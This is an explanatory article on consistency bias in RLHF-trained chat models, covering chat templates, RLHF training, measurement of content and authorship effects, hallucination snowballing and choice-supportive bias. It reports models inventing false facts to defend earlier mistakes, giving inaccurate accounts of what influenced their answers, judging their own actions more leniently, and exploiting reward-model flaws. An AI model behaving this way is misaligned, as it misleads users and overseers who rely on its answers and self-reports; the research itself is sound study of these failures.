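# Consistency bias in RLHF-trained language models: how a model's own earlier answers steer its later ones

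## How a chat model reads its own earlier answers

Consistency bias is the tendency of a language model to produce output that agrees with its own earlier output in a conversation, even where a fresh judgement would differ. A chat model may base its next five answers on a mistake in its first, or keep arguing for one side of a dispute after the evidence has come to favour the other. The tendency matters more as companies run models as agents, which work through long series of steps and take earlier results as given, and as developers ask models to check work they have just done themselves.

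A chat model's earlier answers could steer its later ones for either of two reasons. The model may follow the earlier text because of its content, as it might follow any text in front of it, or because the model wrote it. The remedy depends on the reason. A developer can remove the content if that is the cause, but if the cause is authorship, presenting the same text under another name might be enough. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what a chat model receives as input when it answers and what its training rewarded.

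### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it draws a special end token. A five-hundred-word answer takes several hundred passes, and from the second pass onward the input includes the answer so far.

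The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next word. Barolo notes that the model's internal representation of each token changes with the tokens around it, so "bank" has different representations after "river" and after "money". An earlier answer in the context can therefore change how the model represents the words of the next question.

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text from the web, does not hold conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the name and then continued with text about state governors, an executive order and the calendar. Developers turn such a model into a chat model partly by giving conversations a fixed format. Code called the chat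 template writes the whole conversation as one sequence, with special tokens that show where each message starts and ends and whether its role is system (the developer's instructions), user or assistant (text marked as written by the model). When the user sends a new message, the template adds it to the end, followed by a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

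Only this sequence carries over from one answer to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface as stateless, so a developer sends the full history with every request. Each response "becomes part of a future input", according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. OpenAI also describes its text-generation requests as stateless, with each earlier response appended to the next request as input. Both companies can also keep the history on their servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still processes all of it, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in such a chain as input.

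The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a conversation, so its only record of having written an answer is the text itself and the marker that assigns it to the assistant. For example, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced the assistant turns in real conversations with filler, much of it random Wikipedia passages, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to continue. In one case the model apologised for its "earlier replies", which it called "unrelated garbage text".

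Many current models write out private reasoning before the visible answer, and providers differ in what they do with it afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in the context by default, while earlier Opus models drop it once the user sends a new message. OpenAI offers a similar option for some of its models. The retained reasoning is text in the context rather than a separate memory, so the model reads the reasons for an earlier answer along with the answer itself.

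Only the marker identifies an assistant turn, so anyone with access to the interface can put other text in one. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude. Researchers distinguish on-policy text, which the model generated, from off-policy text, which a person or another model wrote. Off-policy text lets an experimenter show the same words to several models, but it may be text that the model being tested would hardly ever have produced. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged actions in their own turns more leniently mainly when they had generated those actions, so an experiment with planted answers can understate this leniency in ordinary use.

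### What RLHF adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Lambert treats the recipe that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the standard one.

Chat training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers, and train the pretrained model to predict the answers token by token. The early recipe used about 10,000 demonstrations. The training loss usually excludes the request's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than imitate users. For conversations of several turns, developers train on either the last assistant turn or all of them. Either way, the model learns to write answers that follow earlier assistant answers. People who write demonstrations presumably don't contradict themselves between turns, so some pull towards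 consistency may enter before developers train the model on human preferences.

Developers next collect preference comparisons, in which the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a labeller marks the better one. They use comparisons because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to specify one. They then train a reward model on the results, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to output a single number. That number should be higher for the answer that labellers preferred. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this stage.

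In the last stage, the chat model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chat model diverges from its starting version. They do this because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and training on the score alone teaches the chat model to exploit the reward model's flaws.

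In the standard form of RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. The reward therefore does not reflect how an answer affects the rest of a conversation. A prompt can still contain earlier turns, and labellers may then have favoured a reply that fitted the earlier replies or one that corrected them. The method itself does not determine which.

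Current training pipelines are longer. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert helped develop, used about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, and finally applied reinforcement learning to about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. "RLHF-trained" is loose shorthand for a model that has gone through several kinds of training, and comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures the combined effect of all that training.

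Developers train refusals the same way. They include harmful requests among the prompts and pair them with answers that decline, which labellers, or another model working from written rules, mark as better. The reward model learns to score these answers higher, and reinforcement learning makes them more probable. Like other learned tendencies, refusal depends on context. After certain requests the model gives a high probability to the opening words of a refusal, and other text in the context can raise or lower that probability. Some services also run a separate classifier that blocks a request or an answer regardless of what the chat model would have written, so anyone counting refusals has to know which system produced each one.

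### Measuring the bias

The measure of consistency bias is a difference between probabilities. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

content effect = P(output | earlier answer shown) − P(output | earlier answer hidden)

authorship effect = P(output | earlier answer shown as the model's own) − P(output | same answer attributed to someone else)

To isolate the content effect, an experiment should attribute the answer to someone else. Many experiments leave it in an assistant turn, so the first difference also includes any authorship effect.

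An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has told a user that 1,517 is a prime number. It is not, since 37 times 41 makes 1,517. The user then asks how many primes lie between 1,510 and 1,520. The right answer is one (1,511), but a model that stands by its earlier claim will answer two. A researcher runs the second question 200 times in each of three versions:

| Version | Runs answering "two" | Share |
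|---|---|---|
| Earlier claim hidden | 30 | 15% |
| Claim shown as another assistant's | 80 | 40% |
| Claim shown in an assistant turn | 110 | 55% |

The content effect is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points and the authorship effect is 55 − 40 = 15 points. In total, the model's own earlier answer raised the chance of the mistake by 40 points.

Some researchers use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of percentages. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a Yes or a No in the model's previous turn and recorded the shift in log-odds for its answer to a second, different question. The conversation included no instruction for the model to agree with itself. In the invented example, the move from 15% to 55% is a shift of about 1.9. Log-odds suit rare outputs because a rise from 1% to 5% is only four percentage points but a shift of about 1.7.

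The effect can also reverse. In the same study, the earlier answer was represented along a single direction in the model's internal activity, shared across topics. When the researchers pushed the activity a fixed step along that direction, the second answer moved the opposite way for 0–21% of questions in three base models, for 14–49% in their instruction-tuned versions, and for 96% in one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Reporting only an average could easily hide these reversals.

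Researchers also can't rely on asking the model what influenced it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the influence in 16% of cases where another assistant's answer had changed its own, and in none where a user's suggestion had. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the influential suggestions, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Comparing two outputs once is not enough either, because models vary from run to run. In the 8,000 agent runs of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), all four models behaved differently from one run to the next on identical inputs. The example uses 200 runs to account for this variation.

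Deleting an earlier answer also shortens the context and shifts everything after it, and either change could affect the later answer. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took recorded conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264, it rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply, so length was not the cause. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of questions about videos, deleting earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. To control for position, the researchers also masked the replies in the five open-weight models, leaving every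 other token in its place, and the gains persisted.

Li and colleagues found a small average effect, but a few earlier answers caused most of the harm. They took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it was given the same task all at once, and neutralised one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one such change improved the result, although most of the replies they tested made no difference.

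Huang and colleagues used a second model to judge 729 GPT-5.2 replies, and it flagged 104 (14.3%) for carrying over something unwanted from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked to switch data-plotting methods, and the model kept a setting that belonged only to the old one. They then replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and regenerated the 96 flagged replies of the three most common kinds. The judge flagged none of the new replies. This somewhat overstates the effect of the replacement, because some faults would have disappeared on any second attempt. Li and colleagues checked for this on one model by rerunning unedited conversations, and the edits still helped more. The earlier replies in the GPT-5.2 test came from logs of other people's ChatGPT conversations, so the model was carrying over faults from text it had not written. Authorship therefore cannot explain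 the carryover, though the text's place in an assistant turn might.

Changing the attribution is harder than hiding the text. A researcher can state the author in words or move the text between a user turn and an assistant turn. Stating the author has little effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026), 40 model versions rated answers from one to seven. Labeling an answer as the rater's own rather than another model's raised the rating of the same answer by only 0.105 points on average. Khullar and colleagues likewise found that a plain statement of authorship did not by itself make models more lenient, whereas placing the text in an assistant turn did. But moving text into a user turn changes more than its author, because training also teaches models to defer to users.

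### Effects that resemble it

Sycophancy is agreement with the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It can counteract consistency bias. In one test item in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the assistant answers a question correctly and the user then favours a different option. Here consistency bias would lead the model to keep its answer, while sycophancy would lead it to give the answer up. When the user has already praised the earlier answer, both encourage the model to keep it, so an experiment has to keep the user neutral to tell them apart.

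A model can repeat its earlier words verbatim or stand by an earlier claim, and either can occur without the other. In the prime-number example, the answer that indicates agreement, "two", appears nowhere in the earlier turn. With yes-or-no questions, agreement can be distinguished from copying only when agreeing with an earlier "Yes" requires answering "No".

In this literature, "consistency" can also mean giving the same answer to the same question in different words. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change a model's output by a large margin. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in four languages on 97.9% of the political votes put to it, and a Mistral model did so on 50.0%. These tests use separate prompts, so the model has no earlier answer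 in its context to follow. A model could score well on them and still have a strong consistency bias, or score poorly and have a weak one.

### Why some consistency is wanted

A model has to stay consistent with its earlier answers if users are to revise a draft with it, repair a program in stages, or report that the second reference in its list does not work. When Huang and colleagues deleted the whole conversation history, the quality of answers fell substantially, even though 36.4% of the user messages in their sample made sense alone. Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often led to better answers than keeping the full text. Later answers seem to depend much more on what the earlier ones settled than on their wording. Many of those settled points, such as a variable's name or a fictional character's home town, should stand only because they came first.

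Consistency bias is only the part of a model's agreement with its earlier answer that a fresh judgement would not support. A difference in probabilities is not enough to identify that part, because a 40-point rise in the probability of agreeing can be harmful or helpful, depending on whether the earlier answer was right. The simplest solution is to start from an earlier answer that is demonstrably false.

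## Defending an early mistake

In an early test of this kind, Zhang, Press and colleagues put three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). In the first set, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, they listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. A model could therefore justify a wrong answer only with a specific falsehood, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight missing from the list.

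ChatGPT answered 39.87% of questions correctly on average and GPT-4 only 16.6%, and both models justified every wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 was prime and factorised it as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. The researchers then extracted each false claim and asked the same model about it in a new session, for instance whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called these claims snowballed hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but rejects when asked about them separately.

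Since every claim in the second stage was false, a model that tended to answer "no" would have appeared to recognise its mistakes. This tendency could explain the results for prime numbers, where the original error was also a "no", but not those for senators and flights, where the models had wrongly said "yes". A more serious limitation is that the researchers never showed a model the same wrong answer attributed to someone else, so their results cannot separate the effect of the answer's content from the effect of the model having written it.

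### Answering before reasoning

GPT-4 began 95.67% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a model cannot test a large number for primality or trace a route through a large network in the single pass that produces one token. The first token was therefore often a guess, but it stayed in the context and the explanation had to fit it.

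When the researchers told the models to think step by step, the models got every senator question right. Errors fell to 10% or less on the prime numbers and 30% or less on the flights. However, snowballing persisted in the answers that were still wrong, at an average rate of 94.9% for GPT-4. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, then invented a third to complete the list. Making the choice of tokens more random did not help.

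A model that writes token by token has to guess early if the prompt asks for the answer first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) contrasts such models with diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds and can settle the reasoning before the answer, even if the answer appears first on the page. The order matters less for some tasks. In a fact-checking test in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% when it gave its verdict first and 88.0% when it gave its justification first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% and 72.5%, respectively. Judging a claim may need fewer steps that build on each other than finding a route does.

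### What reasoning models changed

Developers now train many models to write long reasoning before they answer, which removes the forced guess at the start. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut the reasoning of three open models short at various points to find out when each had settled on its final solution to a puzzle. Median commitment first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the puzzle's size.

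Even when a model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning may not determine its answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed this activity towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it. This kind of commitment exists before the model writes anything, so deleting earlier text would not remove it.

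*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) applied a check much like the snowballing test to the reasoning of two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A larger model found the faulty step in each wrong answer and, if the step misstated a fact, rewrote it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model answered the separate question correctly. The thinking model made fewer errors overall, but most of its remaining errors were of this kind. Some of these errors may involve facts that the model gets right only part of the time, so a second attempt could succeed even without a change of context.

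*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary chat models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, although the ordinary models did better on a logic test called LogiQA2. Recognising a bad step is easier than abandoning it. Large models in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, yet often failed to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. When the inserted thoughts were short, the smallest model performed 1.3 times as well as the largest.

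Two larger experiments seem to give conflicting results on how far reasoning protects a model from mistakes in its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total inherited from the previous turn did not itself count as an error.

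Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, got worse as the injected errors increased. But with thinking turned on, Qwen3 models stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text, and the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. The thinking models' reasoning did not refer to their previous answers, and deleting the history also helped models without thinking. Both observations support the second reason but don't exclude the first.

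In the other experiment, reasoning gave much less protection. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so they were usually another model's work. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5 was affected much less. Across four sets of competition problems, its accuracy with one wrong draft ranged from about one point higher to six points lower than without one.

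Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not prevent the loss. To see how the draft influenced them, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions they wrote without it. So a model could reject the draft's answer and still follow its approach. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

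The difference between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In the running-total task, a model could ignore its earlier answers and calculate again, but the instruction to verify a draft required it to read the draft closely. If this explanation is right, reasoning helps most when it lets the model start again.

Neither experiment required the mistakes to be the model's own. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar result for seven open-weight models on hard multiple-choice science questions. The researchers drew the planted mistakes at random from the options and placed them in either the user's or the assistant's turns. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a planted mistake. With four options, a single planted mistake would match about a third of wrong answers by chance. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including wrong ones. These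 results suggest that much of the effect comes from the content of the earlier answers, regardless of who gave them.

### The model's own output as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), published two years before the snowballing study, presents a theory that predicts this kind of behaviour. It considers a model that learns to predict the actions of people who have information the model lacks. The model correctly learns to infer that information from people's actions, but when it acts for itself, it wrongly draws the same inference from its own actions.

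In one example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Experts know where it is and always open the right box. A model that observes the experts without knowing in advance where the prize is will correctly find that they open each box half the time and always get the prize.

Now the model has to imitate an expert. It has no information about θ, so it picks at random, say box 1. Bayes' rule then gives:

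p(θ=1 | a=1) = p(a=1 | θ=1) p(θ=1) / [p(a=1 | θ=1) p(θ=1) + p(a=1 | θ=2) p(θ=2)]

= (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, and it would have done the same for box 2, but its real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The error comes from the term p(a | θ), which describes how an expert's choice depends on the prize's location. The model's choice did not depend on it. Causal inference has separate notation for the two cases: p(θ | a) is the probability of θ after observing the action a, and p(θ | do(a)) is the probability of θ after someone sets a from outside. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Seeing it run is evidence about the season, but turning it on yourself is not. In the box example,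 the model opens box 1 with some probability q wherever the prize is, so q cancels:

p(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The mistake can outlast contrary evidence. In a second example, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice is 6-to-1 evidence for machine 3 over any other machine, and the loss is only 3-to-1 evidence against it, so the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the loss is the only evidence, and the probability falls to about 8%.

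Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with ordinary conditioning and three with interventions. In one run with ordinary conditioning, the model chose machine 3 in nineteen rounds, won five times and never tried the best machine. In another, it also settled mainly on a wrong machine. In all three runs with interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best one.

For a language model, the actions are tokens, and θ stands for whatever the writers of the training text knew but did not write down. If the model wrote the second word itself, it should not use that word as evidence about θ when predicting the fourth, though it could if a person had written it. Ordinary next-token prediction uses that evidence in both cases. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that does not know who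 wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know the name, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats it. The prime number example fits this account, because someone who writes that 9,677 is not prime has usually found a factor, which makes a factorisation a likely continuation.

The theory also specifies when the problem does not arise:

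- The context already reveals θ. If the model can see where the prize is, its own choice adds nothing. A context that reveals θ almost completely makes the error negligible.
- The people who produced the training data were not relying on hidden information.
- The action itself determines θ. If the prize goes into whichever box the model opens, the model is right to expect it there. Deciding where a fictional character was born works in this way, because the statement makes itself true.

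Training can also remove the problem. Ortega and colleagues propose having the model act while an expert who knows θ shows what the right action would have been. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates these delusions. They also found that it reduced the delusions in small models playing simple games. In the boxes example, half of the model's random choices lead to the frog, so after retraining on them, opening a box no longer predicts a prize. More data from the experts would not help, however well the model learned to predict them.

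On this account, consistency bias arises because the model treats its own earlier text as it would treat an informed person's. The theory therefore predicts that an earlier answer influences the model through its content, with no additional effect from the model having written it. However, a chat model does receive markers that distinguish its turns from the user's, and training could in principle teach it to give its own earlier guesses less weight as evidence.

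The running-total task fits the two-box example less well, because the numbers were in the context and the model needed no hidden fact to add them correctly. Earlier wrong totals could still be evidence about the writer, for example that the writer is careless.

### Errors that spread through a conversation

An early mistake has more time to do damage in an ordinary conversation. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for faults that carry over from earlier replies. Their main experiment used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, on subjects including coding, mathematics, business and creative writing. They tested Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model wrote its next reply from the full history and from several reduced versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and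 agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74 of them.

| What the model read besides the new message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each assistant reply | Comparable or better quality in three of four models |
| Only the previous exchange | Comparable or better quality in three of four models |
| User messages only | Modestly lower quality |
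| Nothing | Much lower quality in all four models |

Models could manage with so little context partly because more than a third of user messages made sense on their own, and another 30.5% gave feedback specific enough to act on, such as asking for Python instead of Java. Summaries also shortened the median reply by about a quarter. When one user asked for a small test function, the model with the full history largely rebuilt a different function from its first reply, while the model with summaries wrote the one requested.

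The researchers also used 103 school mathematics problems in which the user reveals the details one at a time. Removing the models' earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy lost in this format. One problem asks how much John earns by selling planks cut from an 80-foot tree. When Qwen3-4B had been told only the height, it assumed that the tree was a cylinder ten inches across and calculated its volume. It used that volume in each later step and arrived at $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it used the height instead of a volume and got the right answer, $96.

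An earlier answer can mislead a model even if it was right when the model gave it. In a problem about tea at a party, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the starting amount from the first group of four students. When the user mentioned sixteen more students, the model redid the sum using only the new group and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. In another case, the user corrected GPT-5.2's code for drawing a chart. The model agreed and changed the function names, but kept the addresses of software packages that do not exist.

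In a logged conversation with GPT-4, a user reported that a program meant to keep ten individuals in its population was producing between five and seven. The model's first fix left two individuals, its second left eight, and its third left two again, because the model kept adjusting the same formula without examining the function that caused the fault. The user finally asked for a summary to paste into a new chat.

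Deleting the assistant's replies from every conversation would be a crude remedy, since users often refer to them. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies in its context. This kept more than 99% of the performance of always including them, with 87% of the tokens. However, the classifier only weakly predicted whether the judge would prefer the response written with or without the earlier replies, so much of what makes an earlier reply harmful remains hard to detect in advance.

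The main experiment used logged replies from other models, but the researchers repeated the comparison with each model's own replies in the context. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had done better with the logged replies than without them, but they did worse with their own replies than without them. This reversal could be due to authorship or to a difference in quality, because the logged replies came from frontier models of their time and may have contained fewer mistakes than those of the two small models.

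## Keeping an answer because it is its own

To tell whether a model keeps an answer because it is its own or because it is a good answer, an experimenter has to show the model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with geography questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They also measured how confident the model was in its first answer when it could see that answer and when it could not.

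### A first answer shown or hidden

Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. It was right about three times in four. The researchers recorded its choice and its confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right.

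In the second turn, the model received advice and gave a final answer. The researchers varied three things:

- The model's first answer either stayed in the conversation or gave way to the letters "xx".
- The advice, supposedly from another language model, agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.
- The prompt stated how often the adviser was right, from 50% (pure chance, with two options) to 100%.

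The researchers made up the adviser, so they could set its opinion and accuracy. They ran each of 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because people remember what they have just answered. With a language model, the researchers can remove that memory by replacing the answer with "xx", and still keep the original confidence score.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or was blank, Gemma never changed it.

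Seeing its own first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer. Blank advice gives the model no new information, so its confidence should not have changed. On average, it stayed within 0.001 of its original level when the answer was hidden, but rose by 0.210 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are random variation between runs, and a visible answer might only decide between options the model finds about equally likely. But that would not explain the rise in confidence, which is calculated from the model's probabilities rather than from a single sampled answer.

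Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had also reported the bias in agents built on language models, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. In their tests, it varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and grew when the agents perceived that they were in control.

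To test whether Gemma was copying the visible answer without rereading the question, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, averaged over all kinds of advice, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible. So the model did reread the question, although it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

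Another possible explanation was that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The bias remained, and models changed their answer in 17.2% of trials when it was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

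The effect of seeing the first answer disappeared when the prompt said that the answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then kept the answer in 66.8% of trials when it was visible and 68.7% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. When the visible answer was labeled as its own, Gemma kept it 87% of the time. Seeing the content therefore had an effect of about −2 percentage points, and being told the answer was its own had an effect of about 20. The figures are approximate because they combine two runs of the experiment, but they contradict the self-delusion theory, which predicts an effect of content alone.

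The new prompt also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such statement about Gemma's own answer. That statement could account for part of the 20 points. Still, a perfectly rational model would have less reason to follow its own earlier answer than another model's, because it can make its own judgement again, while the other model's answer may reflect information it lacks.

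### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same trials show an opposing tendency. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the model should have after hearing an adviser disagree. If c is its confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, then its new confidence should be:

c′ = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If a model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall by 19 percentage points, to 56%, and it should keep its answer. But when Gemma's answer was hidden, disagreeing advice moved its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. In this example, its confidence would fall by 48 points, to 27%, and it would change its answer. Agreeing advice moved its confidence by only 1.095 times the correct amount.

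It also follows from the formula that opposing advice should overturn an answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. Gemma gave up answers that it held with much more confidence than that:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
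| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should have had no influence at all.

When Gemma could see its first answer, it still overreacted to opposing advice, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing the answer. But that boost partly offset the overreaction. In the example, the boost raises the model's confidence from 0.75 to 0.96, the overreaction lowers it by about 0.38, and the model keeps its answer with confidence just under 0.6. The example uses averages, and individual trials varied, but it shows how the same model, given the same question and advice, can change its answer or keep it depending on whether that answer is in the context.

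The two errors partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was 0.300 too low on average with its answer hidden and only 0.086 too high with its answer visible. Removing a model's earlier answers would therefore cure one bias and expose the other. How far they cancel depends on the model, as the results of Kumaran and colleagues for opposing advice show:

| Model | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible | Shift in confidence relative to Bayes' rule (hidden) |
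|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time the advice contradicted it, whether or not it could see that answer. With blank advice, it changed a visible answer in 0.7% of trials and a hidden one in 35.2%, so it also had the choice-supportive bias, but contradictory advice outweighed that bias. The reasoning model o1-preview behaved much like the Gemma models, although the researchers tested it on only 150 questions per condition.

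To test whether these tendencies extend beyond questions about latitude, the researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions. Its inputs were Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible, and it weighted opposing advice separately. Without refitting, it closely matched Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems. The version Kumaran and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 reports the same two biases.

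The researchers suggest that RLHF may cause the overreaction by rewarding deference. But they note that a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and Gemma overweighted almost only disagreement. They also conclude that their models showed no confirmation bias, the habit of giving extra weight to information that supports one's view. They could test this properly only with the answer hidden, because a visible answer already pushed confidence close to its maximum.

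*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of conclusions that later facts can strengthen or overturn, reports the opposite. It found a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening a conclusion but still affirmed the conclusion in the same turn. The results may differ because the adviser in the latitude task stated the rival answer outright, while models in *DERELAB* had to work out what a new fact implied about the conclusion.

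### The same text in another turn

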